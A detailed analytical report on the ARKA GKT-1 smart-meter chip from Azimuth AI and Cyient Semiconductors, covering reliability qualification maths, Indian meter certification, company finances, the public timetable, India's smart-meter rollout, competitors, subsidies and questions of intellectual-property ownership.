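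Delays can begin before the samples exist. In *Power For AI Is A Trillion-Dollar Opportunity*, Agarwal and Aafreen interviewed the founders of C2i Semiconductors, an Indian startup that designs power chips for AI servers. The founders called the schedule their biggest risk between tape-out and first silicon. Their design shares a wafer with other companies' designs, which saves money but ties them to a common timetable. They also expected the silicon to behave differently from the simulation, partly because the package, the circuit board and the components around the chip are hard to model. A metering chip is also sensitive to the effects of these parts because it measures microvolt signals.

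A chip that works on the bench at 25 °C may not work in a meter box in summer. During characterization, engineers measure dozens or hundreds of samples at temperatures from about −40 °C to 85 °C and at the lowest and highest supply voltages. The foundry can also make some wafers with deliberately fast or slow transistors to imitate the variation in normal production.

One important measurement for a meter chip is the drift of its voltage reference, the fixed voltage against which the converter compares its inputs. If the reference rises by 0.1%, the voltage and current readings both fall by 0.1%, and the calculated power falls by 0.2%. A reference that drifts by 50 parts per million per degree changes by 0.225% between 25 °C and 70 °C, which would cause a power error of 0.45%, almost half the error allowed for a class 1 meter. At 10 parts per million per degree, the power error would be 0.09%.

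Software can correct a predictable drift if the chip measures its own temperature. Other faults need a change to the circuits, and the cost depends on where the change is. Foundries can hold back some wafers before adding the metal layers that connect the transistors. If new connections can fix the fault, the designers replace a few masks and can have new samples in about two months. A change to the transistors requires a second full tape-out, with new wafers from the start.

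Azimuth has not disclosed how many tape-outs the ARKA GKT-1 needed. Its January statement that the chip was in "full qualification" suggests the company considered the design final, because changing the circuits later would have meant repeating some of the tests.

### What a life test can prove

The main qualification test for a chip's lifetime is the high-temperature operating life test. Engineers take 77 chips from each of three production lots, run them at 125 °C for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and measure them again. All 231 must still meet their specifications.

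These conditions match JESD47L, the December 2022 revision of the qualification standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's main standards body. The standard requires the silicon itself, which runs warmer than the air around it, to be at least 125 °C. The supply voltage must be at least the chip's maximum operating voltage.

The sample is large enough to catch a common weakness but not a rare one. If 1% of all chips would fail the test, a sample of 231 would still have no failures about 10% of the time. If the weakness were confined to one lot and affected 3% of its chips, the 77 chips tested from that lot would also have no failures about 10% of the time.

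The test uses heat because many of the processes that wear out a chip run faster at higher temperatures. The Arrhenius equation estimates how much faster:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly a failure process depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin. A common assumption for E is 0.7 eV. If the silicon in a meter runs at 55 °C, the calculation is

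exp[(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15)] = exp(4.35) ≈ 78

Each hour of the test therefore represents about 78 hours in the meter, so the full 1,000 hours represent nearly nine years.

To get a failure rate, engineers multiply the number of chips by the time each one represents. For 231 chips the total is about 17.9 million device-hours. No failures in that time does not mean a failure rate of zero, but it makes high rates unlikely. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T device-hours is e^(−λT). At 60% confidence, the usual level in the industry, the upper limit is the rate that would have produced at least one failure 60% of the time:

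e^(−λT) = 0.4, so λ = 0.916 / T ≈ 51 per billion device-hours

Together, ten million meters run for about 87.7 billion hours a year. At 51 failures per billion hours, about 4,500 of the meters, or one in 2,200, would have a chip failure each year. That failure rate is the highest still compatible with the test at this confidence level. A good chip may fail far less often, but the test is too small to show it. To lower the limit to 10 per billion hours, Azimuth would need to run the same test on about 1,200 chips, again without a failure.

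The result also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Silicon temperature in use | Activation energy | Confidence | Years represented | Upper limit per billion hours | Yearly failures in ten million meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 0.7 eV | 60% | 8.9 | 51 | 4,500 |
| 55 °C | 0.7 eV | 90% | 8.9 | 128 | 11,300 |
| 70 °C | 0.7 eV | 60% | 3.0 | 151 | 13,200 |
| 55 °C | 0.5 eV | 60% | 2.6 | 177 | 15,500 |

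Average temperatures can be misleading because hot hours do much more damage than cool ones. A chip that spends half its time at 70 °C and half at 40 °C averages 55 °C, but the acceleration falls from 78 to about 48, so the test represents 5.4 years instead of nearly nine. A buyer in a hot region should ask what temperature the supplier assumed and whether anyone has measured it inside a closed meter box in the sun.

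The constant failure rate is an assumption too. Chips with manufacturing flaws tend to fail early, and all chips eventually wear out. JESD47L has a separate test for early failures, which uses larger samples and takes less time. Wear-out is harder to rule out for a meter that should last 15 years. Even if the chip stayed at 55 °C in use, the test would have to run for about 1,700 hours to represent 15 years.

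Heat also does not reveal every weakness. A full qualification therefore includes:

- humidity tests, often at 130 °C and 85% relative humidity for 96 hours, to find moisture that gets through the package
- hundreds of cycles between very low and very high temperatures, to find cracks in the package and its connections
- electrostatic discharges into the pins
- tests of how well the flash memory keeps its contents after many writes.

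Azimuth has not published its test plan or results, or named the standard it uses. A meter maker can ask for a qualification report that lists the lots, sample sizes, conditions and failures for each test. Suppliers sometimes save time by reusing data from another chip made on the same process, so the report should identify any such data.

The 4,500 failures a year include only those of the chip. Other parts of a meter, such as the power supply's capacitors, the disconnect switch, the battery and the solder joints, can fail long before the chip does.

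### From a qualified chip to an approved meter

Meter makers can begin work with early samples while the supplier finishes qualification. They design a circuit board, adapt their software, calibrate prototypes and connect them to a utility's network. Problems at this stage often come from the way parts interact. For example, a cellular module that draws a burst of current each time it transmits can disturb the chip's power supply and add noise to its readings. The meter maker may be able to fix this with a better board layout, or it may find a weakness that the chip's designers have to correct.

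The finished meter then has to meet several Indian standards. IS 16444 covers smart meters. Part 1 applies to meters that carry the customer's current directly, which includes most household meters, and Part 2 applies to meters that measure large currents through transformers. IS 13779 is the underlying standard for ordinary electronic meters of accuracy classes 1 and 2. IS 15959, which is based on the international protocol DLMS/COSEM, sets out how a meter exchanges data with the utility.

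A government quality control order requires smart meters to carry the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) mark, and the meter maker needs a licence from the bureau to use it. An accredited laboratory, such as the state-run Central Power Research Institute, runs the type tests, a full set of tests on samples of one design. Any radio or cellular module in the meter also needs telecom approvals.

The chip needs no BIS licence of its own, but its quality affects many of the results.

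| Area | Tests on the chip | Tests on the finished meter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Noise, linearity and drift | Errors from low to maximum current, at several power factors |
| Electrical stress | Discharges into the pins | Surges, impulse voltages, and discharges onto the case |
| Climate | Operating life, humidity and temperature cycling | Dry heat, cold and damp heat |
| Memory | Flash wear and data retention | Energy totals that survive a power cut |
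| Communication | Working data ports | Correct IS 15959 messages, and approval of the radio |
| Disconnection | A correct control signal | Repeated switching of the full load current |
| Security | Secure boot and protected keys | Rejection of unauthorised commands |

A meter maker that replaces its existing chip with the ARKA GKT-1 will probably have to repeat most of the type tests, because the new chip changes both the measurement circuit and the software. The old certificate would not show that the new version had passed, even if the model name stayed the same.

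After approval, utilities often pilot a new meter in a limited area. A pilot is a weak test of the chip's reliability. If 1,000 meters run for six months without a chip failure, they accumulate about 4.4 million operating hours. At 60% confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 210 per billion hours, four times the limit from the life test.

The pilot is much better at finding faults that occur only in real homes and networks, such as a software update that fails when the signal is poor. If a fault affects one meter in 1,000, a pilot with 1,000 meters has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty meter. Utilities can also put an accurate reference meter next to some of the new ones and compare the monthly totals.

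The supplier has to order wafers four or five months before it delivers finished chips, so to ramp up in December it must order by about August, possibly before the pilot has ended. If the pilot reveals a fault in the circuits, the supplier may have to scrap those wafers. Waiting for the pilot's results avoids that risk but delays volume deliveries by months.

Volume production also exposes variation that a few sample lots could miss. Suppose 0.01% of the chips that pass the factory's final test are faulty. A meter maker that builds 1,000 prototypes will probably see none, but one that buys five million chips a year will receive about 500 faulty ones. Most should fail during meter calibration, and some will fail later in customers' homes. The supplier can then cut open the failed chips, trace the fault to a lot or a process step, and change the final test to catch it.

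### What Cyient Semiconductors does

Azimuth depends on Cyient Semiconductors for much of this work. Rediff's *India Launches First Gen IP Powered Silicon Chip* quotes Bodanapu at the launch describing the job as "taking on design through fab, OSAT management, and final chip delivery". OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) companies package and test chips for others. Cyient Semiconductors owns no foundry. It places the orders, follows up problems with the factories and delivers the finished chips.

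In its August 2026 presentations to investors, Cyient added inventory management to the list and promised "production-ready devices at the customer's doorstep". Such an arrangement spares a small company from hiring a supply-chain team. But a late or faulty delivery may be outside Azimuth's direct control, so a meter maker should find out which of the two companies will investigate failed chips and pay for replacements.

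Someone also has to pay the foundry before the customer pays for the chips. If Azimuth needs five million chips a year at 80 cents each, and the customer's money arrives five months after the foundry is paid, about $1.7 million is tied up at any time. The contract between the two companies is not public, so it is unclear which of them would provide that money.

Cyient Semiconductors is better placed to take the chip to volume production than it was at the launch. In May 2026 it announced financing of about $10 million in equity and $20 million in debt. Bodanapu told analysts in July that the round had closed, according to Cyient's *Q1 FY2027 Results Conference Call* (2026). The planned validation and testing facility in India could speed up later chips or corrections, but it is probably too late for most of the ARKA GKT-1's qualification, which was under way in January.

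In November, GlobalFoundries agreed to invest another $10 million in Cyient Semiconductors at a valuation of $510 million including the new money, according to Business Standard's *Cyient Semiconductors secures $10 million investment from GlobalFoundries* (2026). That would give GlobalFoundries about 2% of the company. GlobalFoundries offers a 40 nm process, so it could be the unnamed foundry that makes the ARKA GKT-1.

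Cyient Semiconductors' purchase of Kinetic Technologies may help the move to volume production more directly. *Cyient Semiconductor Announces Successful Close of Majority Investment in Kinetic Technologies* (2026) describes a business with more than 250 products in high volume and its own operations and logistics in Asia and Europe. Kinetic ships about 250 million chips a year, so an extra five million for Azimuth would add only 2%. The combined company should also get better terms from packaging and testing firms than Azimuth could get alone.

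Cyient's semiconductor segment lost ₹284 million (about $3 million) before finance costs in April to June 2026, on revenue of $17.9 million, and Bodanapu did not expect it to break even until the financial year ending in March 2028. Much of the cash is going into high-voltage power chips, mainly for data centres, and he expected these chips to need funding for at least another four or five quarters. Cyient plans for custom chips such as Azimuth's to help pay for them. That gives Cyient Semiconductors a reason to deliver the meter chip, but its best engineers may be in greater demand elsewhere.

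### The public timetable

The companies had samples to show when Vaishnaw launched the ARKA GKT-1 on 17 November 2025, but a launch does not require a chip to have passed any particular test. The next day, Das described the chip as production-ready but reported that Azimuth and Cyient were still carrying out the final technical evaluation needed to put it into meters. In *Azimut AI & Cyient Unveil India’s First-Gen IP-Powered Silicon Chip*, Patil (2025) summarised an interview in which Bodanapu gave a later date.

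| Date of statement | Speaker | Status or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Krishna Bodanapu, Cyient | Chipset ready by the end of 2026 |
| 18 November 2025 | Sridevi Badiga, Azimuth | Deployment "as early as June 2026" |
| Early January 2026 | Azimuth | In qualification and customer testing; production volumes later in 2026 |

The dates are compatible if June referred to a pilot or the first deliveries to meter makers, and the end of the year referred to volume production. They are harder to reconcile if June referred to large numbers of meters in homes. A chip that was in qualification in January might finish between May and July. If the meter maker had its design ready by then, approval could come between September and November, and a three-month pilot would end between December 2026 and February 2027. Azimuth could have saved several months by running these steps in parallel.

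Calling the chip "production-ready" was generous, since it was still in qualification seven weeks later. The term may have meant only that the design was final. In January, Yasarapu said the chip's progress would let Azimuth "expand beyond pilots," which suggests that some pilots had begun or were close, but he didn't name a utility or say how many meters were involved.

Cyient's usual development times make a production ramp in 2026 plausible. In its August presentations, Cyient said its standard products take about 120 to 150 weeks to go from specification to volume production. Das reported that Azimuth had built the chip over two years, which implies a start around November 2023. Adding 120 to 150 weeks gives a date between March and October 2026. However, the slide's heading gives the same range for the time from concept to samples. If the heading is correct, volume production would come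 later.

### What Cyient reported during 2026

Cyient has good reason to publicise a successful production ramp. In April, Bodanapu's opening remarks on the semiconductor business in Cyient's *Q4 FY26 Results Conference Call* (2026) covered the Kinetic purchase, custom chips in general and a contract to modernise a government chip factory in Mohali, but not the ARKA GKT-1. He did not mention the chip in his opening remarks in July either, a month after the earliest date for deployment.

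The August presentations listed a custom chip for smart metering and the launch of "India's First Intelligent Power Silicon", but reported no shipments of either. A slide of six major wins over 15 months omitted the ARKA GKT-1, although the chip was launched in that period.

If Cyient Semiconductors delivers the finished chips, its sales should rise when production ramps up. Excluding Kinetic, the segment's revenue rose from $7.2 million in January to March 2026 to $7.5 million in April to June. If the whole increase had come from the ARKA GKT-1 at $1 a chip, it would represent about 300,000 chips. The number could have been larger if revenue from other work fell, but shipments of several million by June are very unlikely. This is consistent with Azimuth's plan to begin volume production later in the year.

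Azimuth's losses changed more noticeably. Cyient's *Outcome of Board meeting* (2026) names Azimuth as the group's only associate, so the group's share of losses from associates is all from Azimuth. The table converts that share into Azimuth's total loss, assuming Cyient still held 27.62% of the company.

| Period | Cyient's share of the loss | Azimuth's implied loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | ₹25 million | ₹30 million |
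| July–December 2025 | ₹71 million | ₹43 million |
| January–March 2026 | ₹17 million | ₹21 million |
| April–June 2026 | ₹12 million | ₹14 million |

Azimuth's implied loss in the latest quarter was about ₹43 million ($460,000). Part of the fall could be because the January round reduced Cyient's stake. But even if the stake had dropped to 20%, Azimuth would have lost about ₹20 million a month, less than half its rate in late 2025.

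Lower losses could mean that Azimuth had already paid most of its development bills, or that a customer had started paying for chips or engineering. They could also mean that the company had cut spending because the ramp was late. Buying wafers for future sales would not help show which explanation is right, because accountants treat wafers as inventory and record their cost only when the chips are sold.

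Cyient published its next results in October. Business Today's *Cyient shares hit 1 year high in weak market* (2026) reports that JP Morgan called the quarter strong, with revenue and margins well above expectations. Group results are a poor guide to sales of the meter chip, since a million chips at $1 each would have been less than 0.5% of the group's $219 million revenue in the previous quarter. The transcript of the October call is a better place to look for news of the production ramp.

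None of the Cyient statements from April to August confirms that Azimuth finished qualification, a meter with the chip won approval or volume shipments began. Evertiq listed qualification and supply-chain management among Cyient Semiconductors' services in November 2026, but did not mention the ARKA GKT-1. The chip's status is therefore unconfirmed. Chip suppliers often keep customers' orders confidential, and a ramp that started in late 2026 might not appear in Cyient's results until early 2027. A completed qualification report, a BIS licence for a meter with the chip, or a meter maker's statement that it is buying the chip in volume would each be stronger evidence than another announcement that production is on track.

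## Winning orders from meter makers and utilities

In India, utilities often hire a service provider to install and run their meters. The provider buys the meters from a meter maker, which chooses the chips. Azimuth AI therefore has to win over the meter maker, which will have to answer to both the provider and the utility if the ARKA GKT-1 fails.

### From the tender to the chip

Most new smart meters in India come through the Revamped Distribution Sector Scheme (RDSS), a national programme to improve the finances of electricity distributors. The power minister told parliament that the metering part is a public-private partnership (IANS, *4.76 crore smart meters installed to streamline power sector*, 2025). A utility holds a tender to choose an advanced metering infrastructure service provider, which finances and installs the meters and maintains them for years. The tender documents specify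 what a meter must do and which standards it must meet, but generally leave the choice of chip to the meter maker.

In an interview with Pillai (2026), *Smart meters are evolving from standalone devices into core digital infrastructure*, Jitendra Kumar Agarwal of Genus Power, one of the largest providers, explained how utilities pay. The provider can start invoicing once the utility certifies that the whole system works. The two companies then test new meters on site, usually in monthly batches, and the provider can charge only for those that pass. An unreliable chip would therefore delay payment for meters the provider has already bought and installed.

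According to Silicon Labs' *Powering India's Energy Future* (2024), utilities require 99.9% reliability in delivering meter data, with readings every 15 minutes. If that target applied to each meter over a year, it would allow about nine hours of missing data from all causes, including the radio network, so a chip that froze for one night could use up the whole allowance.

Genus also makes meters. It can produce about 18 million a year and is the exclusive meter supplier to the projects it runs with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Other providers can choose among many makers. The Central Electricity Authority, a government technical body, named 45 licensed smart-meter manufacturers in its *List of Net Meter Manufacturers* (2024).

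India installed 36.3 million smart meters in the year to March 2026, or about 800,000 for each of those 45 companies if they had equal shares. Azimuth could supply the chips for every meter made by a company of that size and still sell fewer than a million a year. Supplying a quarter of Genus's capacity would take 4.5 million chips. Azimuth's volume therefore depends mainly on whether it can win orders from one or two of the largest makers.

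### What the chip is worth in a £93 meter

In 2025, the Indian state of Goa chose DigiSmart, a subsidiary of the British company CyanConnode, to supply and run about 750,000 smart meters for £70 million ($92.8 million), according to Enlit World's *CyanConnode to deploy 750,000 smart meters in India*. That price, about £93 ($124) a meter, covers the meters, radio and cellular links, cloud services and data management, with 27 months for installation and 93 months of support. The award was a letter of intent, which comes before the full work order.

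The table compares the contract with the cost of a chip, assuming a chip sells for $1.80, a new design saves the meter maker 30 cents a meter, and replacing a failed meter costs $30, including the visit.

| Item | Per meter | For 750,000 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contract | $124 | $92.8 million |
| Metering chip | $1.80 | $1.35 million |
| Saving from a cheaper design | $0.30 | $225,000 |
| Replacing 1% of the meters | $0.30 on average | $225,000 |

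The chip accounts for about 1.5% of the contract. The 30-cent saving would disappear if the new design caused one more meter in a hundred to fail during the ten years. The meter maker would keep most of the saving, while the service provider would normally deal with the failures, so a sensible provider would be wary of an unproven chip.

Goa's price is higher than the national average. The Ministry of Power put the cost of the 203.3 million meters sanctioned under the scheme at ₹1.31 trillion, or about $70 per meter. Genus's outstanding orders, worth about ₹270 billion for 28 million meters, average a little over $100 per meter. These contracts may cover different services, but even at $70 per meter, a $1.80 chip would be less than 3% of the cost.

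Inaccurate readings could cost the utility more than broken meters. If a home uses 200 kWh a month at 7 cents per kWh and its meter drifts until it reads 2% too low, the utility loses 28 cents a month. Across all 750,000 meters, the loss would be $2.5 million a year, almost twice the price of all the chips. Readings that are too high would do more damage to public trust, which is already fragile. T&D India's *India's smart meter population at 7.24 crore* (2026) reports that the power ministry is promoting check meters, which let customers compare the new readings with a second instrument.

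Installed meters would keep working if Azimuth closed, but the meter maker would immediately have to find another chip for the rest of its order, redesign the meter and have it approved again. Later, there might be nobody who could fix a security flaw in the low-level software Azimuth supplied. A stock of spare chips would solve part of this cheaply. If 1% of Goa's meters failed each year of the support period, the provider would need about 58,000 replacement meters, whose chips would cost around $105,000.

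The utility would gain little from a cheaper chip, because its contract already fixes what it pays. It could gain much more from a chip that detected failing connections. But the meter maker has no reason to pay extra for one unless the tender requires it. Azimuth therefore has to persuade utilities to write edge AI into their tenders, or sell the ARKA GKT-1 on price and integration alone.

Many Indian utilities make little use of the smart meters they have. Only about 9% of installed smart meters were in prepaid mode in April 2026, according to figures from the credit rating agency CareEdge in IANS's *India must raise smart meter rollout to 2.5 lakh units a day* (2026). About 49% of bills used automated readings. A utility that hasn't yet connected its meters to its billing system is unlikely to prioritize AI inside the meter.

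### Why a chosen chip tends to stay

A meter maker that changes its chip has to pay for a new design and new approval tests, and it ends up with two kinds of meter in the field. For the rest of a ten-year contract, its engineers have to prepare and test each software update for both kinds, and its repair teams have to stock parts for both. The easiest time to change chips is when the company is designing a new meter anyway, which may happen only once in several years.

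Meter makers want evidence that a chip has worked for years in large numbers of homes, but a new supplier can collect that evidence only after someone has bought the chip. New suppliers usually start with small orders. A meter maker might put the new chip in one model, or use it as a second source in case its main supplier runs short. These orders help prove that the chip works, but they bring in little money. An order the size of Goa's would cover less than 5% of the 17 million chips Azimuth and its partner need to break even at a margin of $1 per chip.

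Tenders not yet awarded are a better opportunity than contracts already under way. In January 2026, Tamil Nadu was evaluating new bids for about 30 million meters after cancelling an earlier round, and Genus expected new tenders in Delhi. But bidders would still prefer a meter that already has its approvals. The ARKA GKT-1 was still in qualification that month, so it was probably too late for the first deliveries under those contracts.

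### India's smart-meter programme

India aims to install 250 million smart meters by March 2028. According to T&D India, which cites a ministerial reply to parliament, utilities had installed 72.4 million by 30 June 2026. Of these, 57.3 million came under the national scheme.

The government has sanctioned 203.3 million meters under the scheme. About 197.9 million are for customers and 5.3 million are for distribution transformers, which supply groups of homes. Another 205,000 are for feeders, the lines that carry power to those transformers. The scheme was originally due to run until the financial year 2025-26, according to Devdiscourse's *Nearly 5.5 cr smart electricity metres installed across country under RDSS*. It now ends on 31 March 2028.

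India installed 4.8 million meters in the year to March 2024, 14.7 million the next year and 36.3 million the year after, or about 99,000 a day in that last year. CareEdge calculated that the country needs nearly 250,000 a day to meet its target, and the required pace had risen further by the end of June.

| Goal | Meters left on 30 June 2026 | Pace needed to meet the deadline | Finish at 99,000 a day |
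|---|---|---|---|
| National target of 250 million | 177.6 million | 278,000 a day | Around May 2031 |
| 203.3 million sanctioned meters | 146.0 million | 228,000 a day | Around July 2030 |

The last row assumes that every new meter comes under the scheme. A finish in 2028 looks very unlikely, because installation shows little sign yet of speeding up enough. CareEdge counted about 65 million meters in April, so utilities installed roughly 7 million more by the end of June. Even if that took only two months, the pace was about 120,000 a day.

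Progress varies widely between states. By June, Jammu and Kashmir had installed 65% of its sanctioned meters, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Installs 9.71 Lakh Smart Meters Under RDSS*. CareEdge put the share at about 52% in Bihar and 32% in Uttar Pradesh. In Madhya Pradesh, the share was 40% by September, based on the totals in Free Press Journal's *Madhya Pradesh Smart Meter Installation Falls Short Of Target* (2026).

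The minister attributed the delays to late model tender documents, slow approvals and contracts, trouble with the public-private model and too little contact with customers. Agarwal added that customer records often do not match what installers find, that older billing systems cannot handle prepaid meters, and that some utilities ask for meters at scattered addresses instead of street by street. Neither man mentioned a shortage of chips, so a new metering chip would do little to speed up the programme.

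The central government has also paid out little of the ₹242 billion it committed to smart metering. It had released ₹27 billion, or 11%, by August 2026, according to IANS's *RDSS supports loss reduction infrastructure works, smart metering* (2026). Service providers have to finance most of the work themselves, which limits how quickly they can order meters.

The delay gives Azimuth more time to win large orders. If the programme had kept to its timetable, a chip that reached meter makers in early 2027 would have had little more than a year of them left. The 17 million chips Azimuth needs to sell to break even equal about a tenth of the meters still to be installed in June 2026. Azimuth can't compete for all of those, because providers such as Genus have already signed contracts for tens of millions of them, often with a meter design that is already approved.

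### Competing suppliers

India's meter makers have long bought their chips from abroad. In Electronics For You's *First National Chip Project* (2022), Ajay Saini listed Analog Devices and Atmel of the United States, STMicroelectronics, SAMES of South Africa and several Chinese companies as suppliers. Microchip had bought Atmel in 2016. Saini was a group director at the Semi-Conductor Laboratory, the government chip factory in Mohali that Cyient now has a contract to modernise.

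STMicroelectronics is a particularly relevant competitor because it has already sold a highly integrated metering chip in India. The Indian company Velankani built meters around STMicroelectronics' STCOMET, a multi-core SoC that combines all the main functions of a smart meter, according to ElectronicsB2B. Those meters also send data over the power lines, a function absent from the launch descriptions of the ARKA GKT-1. A chip that combines several processors with the measurement circuits is therefore not new to Indian meter makers, though Azimuth's may be cheaper or better.

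Silicon Labs is more likely to supply a chip used alongside Azimuth AI's than to compete with it. Silicon Labs had shipped four million FG23 chips for Indian smart meters by December 2024, but the FG23 is a radio chip, and a meter that uses one still needs a chip to measure energy.

Azimuth also faces Indian competitors, which weakens its appeal as the local choice. MoneyWorks4Me's *MosChip Technologies gets MeitY’s nod to develop smart energy meter IC* (2024) reports that MosChip won government approval in June 2024 to develop a smart-meter chip for India and other markets. Latief's *India pushes locally-made smart meter and EV tech* (2023) reports that the state research body C-DAC has transferred smart-metering technology to private companies, though that technology may not include a chip. If MosChip finishes its design, a meter maker that wants an Indian supplier will be able to use each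 company's offer to bargain with the other.

### The search for a named customer

Azimuth has not publicly named a customer for the ARKA GKT-1. Its early announcements mention only an unnamed equipment maker for which it was developing the chip. At the launch, Das reported that Cyient would supply the chip to unnamed "clients building smart electricity meters". *Azimuth AI Raises New Funding As Smart-Utility Edge-AI Chip Moves Toward Production* (Chowdhry, 2026) mentions customer testing but does not name any customers.

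Cyient was no more specific on its July 2026 results call, where Bodanapu said its pipeline for custom chips exceeded $100 million and included "blue-chip marquee clients". A pipeline includes possible orders as well as signed ones, and this one covers every custom chip Cyient is working on.

The silence could have an ordinary explanation, since meter makers rarely advertise which chips they use and a customer still testing one has nothing to announce. But the original equipment maker's identity matters because it would show whether Azimuth has one committed buyer or is still looking for its first. If that company sells mainly outside India, Azimuth's early sales may depend much less on the Indian programme than the launch suggested.

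### Government support and the American parent

The main Indian subsidy for chip designers is the Design Linked Incentive. PIB's *Design Linked Incentive Scheme* (2026), a note from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes two payments:

- The government reimburses up to half of a company's eligible design spending, to a maximum of ₹150 million (about $1.6 million) per application.
- Once the chip is in electronic products, the company receives 6% to 4% of its net sales for five years, to a maximum of ₹300 million (about $3.2 million).

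The two maximums add up to 30% of the ₹1.5 billion that Das reported for the ARKA GKT-1 project. At an average rate of 5%, a company that sold five million chips a year at $1.80 each would receive about $450,000 annually, or 9 cents a chip. MosChip could use such a payment to undercut a competitor that did not receive one.

Azimuth may be that competitor. Startups and small companies can claim both payments, and other domestic companies can claim the second. A company is domestic if resident Indian citizens own it, which under Indian foreign-investment policy generally means that they hold more than half of its capital, directly or through Indian companies that residents own and control. Azimuth appears to fall short. The Hindu's *Cyient acquires 27.3% stake in fabless custom ASIC firm Azimuth AI* (2024) calls it a US company, and its known investors include firms in California and Abu Dhabi.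 Cyient's 27.62% would not be enough even if all of it counted as Indian.

Azimuth's Hyderabad business might qualify as a startup or small company if it is a separate Indian company that meets those definitions. The American parent could not, because the startup definition covers only companies registered in India. PIB's note names several companies that the scheme supports, but not Azimuth. Unless Azimuth announces an approval, its finances are best judged without the subsidy.

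The scheme has been slow to produce finished chips. By January 2026 its 24 projects, some of them for energy meters, had produced 16 tape-outs and six fabricated chips. Tape-outs had passed 30 by August, according to IANS's *DLI-backed Aheesa advances indigenous semiconductor design with VIHAAN chip* (2026).

In July 2026, the government also approved Semicon 2.0, a ₹1.275 trillion (about $13 billion) programme for chip design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and research, up from ₹760 billion for the earlier programme. Whether Azimuth can benefit depends on the detailed rules for design companies, especially those on foreign ownership. It could also benefit indirectly if the money brings more packaging and testing to India.

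### What 20% to 30% local value could mean

Local-content rules could help Azimuth without any subsidy. India's general procurement order favours suppliers whose products have at least 50% local content, with a lower category for those between 20% and 50%. Each tender's conditions determine how far this preference applies to meters that a private service provider buys.

Badiga's estimate of 20% to 30% local value addition matters here, but it is unclear what the percentage refers to. It is more plausible as a share of the chip's value than of the whole meter's. If a meter costs $25 to build, 20% to 30% of that is $5 to $7.50, several times the likely price of the chip. On a $1.80 chip, it would be 36 to 54 cents, or about 2% of the meter's cost.

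The foreign factory also complicates the calculation. Suppose a finished chip enters India at a cost of 80 cents and an Indian company sells it for $1.80. Up to $1, or 4% of a $25 meter, might count as Indian value, less any licence fees the company paid to its American parent. If the parent sold the chip directly to the meter maker, the whole $1.80 could count as an import.

Four more percentage points of local content could still decide an order by raising a meter from 47% to 51%, which would move it into the favoured category. For most meters, though, the casing, circuit board, assembly and other parts matter much more than the metering chip.

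### Is it India's first?

The companies and their supporters have called the ARKA GKT-1 India's first in several different ways. Bodanapu told ANI, in an interview that Asianet Newsable published, that it was "the first indigenously designed chip that is being launched" and the first power chip of its kind to be designed in India. Evertiq repeated the companies' phrase "India's first-generation intelligent-power platform-on-a-chip", which could simply mean the first generation of this product. In its funding announcement, Azimuth called the chip India's first silicon focused on smart utilities. Das was more cautious and wrote that the companies present it as "one of the first" privately designed and commercialised SoCs.

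A useful test must specify what the chip does, who designed it, who owns the design and what stage the chip has reached, because each choice changes the answer.

| Version of the claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First chip designed in India | IIT Madras had designed the Moushik SoC, and the Mohali laboratory had made it, by 2022 | False |
| First Indian power chip | "Power chip" has no clear meaning here, since the ARKA GKT-1's known purpose is measurement and computing | Too vague to test |
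| First Indian metering chip to reach a public launch | An attempt in the 1980s failed, and MosChip had approval to develop one by June 2024 | Plausible but unproven |
| First Indian metering chip in volume production | Azimuth has not confirmed volume production | Unproven |

Saini recounts that engineers at Semiconductor Complex Ltd, as the Mohali laboratory was then known, began designing a chip for energy meters in the late 1980s. A fire destroyed the factory in 1989, and they never finished the chip. When the factory reopened, it concentrated on other products. The unfinished project does not disprove Azimuth's claim to have launched the first Indian metering chip.

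Foreign companies' design centres in India are a more serious problem for the claim. Saini notes that Indian engineers have designed many chips for multinational companies, which own the results. Some of those engineers may well have worked on metering chips. The claim can exclude their work only if it requires the chip's owner, as well as its designers, to be Indian, and that definition could also exclude the ARKA GKT-1 because Azimuth has an American parent.

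Bodanapu said an overseas factory makes the chip because India has little chipmaking capacity. Saini wanted India to make its own metering chips and argued that older 90 nm or 180 nm processes would be good enough. Azimuth's use of a 40 nm process abroad does not advance that goal.

### Who holds the intellectual property

Bodanapu said at the launch that "the IP will reside in India", and the distributor IBS Electronics described the intellectual property as "fully owned in India", but neither named the company that owns it.

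Cyient is probably not the main owner of the chip's design. In July 2026, Bodanapu distinguished between Cyient's custom-chip business, which designs and supplies chips for other companies, and its own products, whose intellectual property it will own. He had described the ARKA GKT-1 at its launch as a custom turnkey project. Cyient Semiconductors may have kept the rights to some circuits it brought to the design, but Azimuth would normally own the rest.

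The remaining question is which Azimuth company owns the intellectual property. American startups with engineers in India often have the Indian subsidiary assign its inventions to the parent, partly because investors want the company they own to hold the valuable assets. If Azimuth did this, its engineers and design files could be in Hyderabad while the legal owner was in the United States. The Indian subsidiary could instead own everything, which would put the property in India but still under the parent's control.

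The difference could matter to an Indian utility. In a dispute between the Indian and US governments, US export rules might restrict what a US owner could supply. If Azimuth closed, the owner's creditors could sell the design, and courts in the owner's country would probably oversee the sale. A meter maker that wanted to keep the chip in production would have to negotiate with the creditors.

Public records could settle much of this. Das calls the chip "locally patented", so the patent registers should list an owner. An Indian patent alone wouldn't prove Indian ownership, because foreign companies can hold those too. India also has a register of chip layouts, which would show who claimed this one. If the chip contains licensed parts, such as processor cores, those would still belong to their suppliers, and "fully owned" would be an exaggeration.
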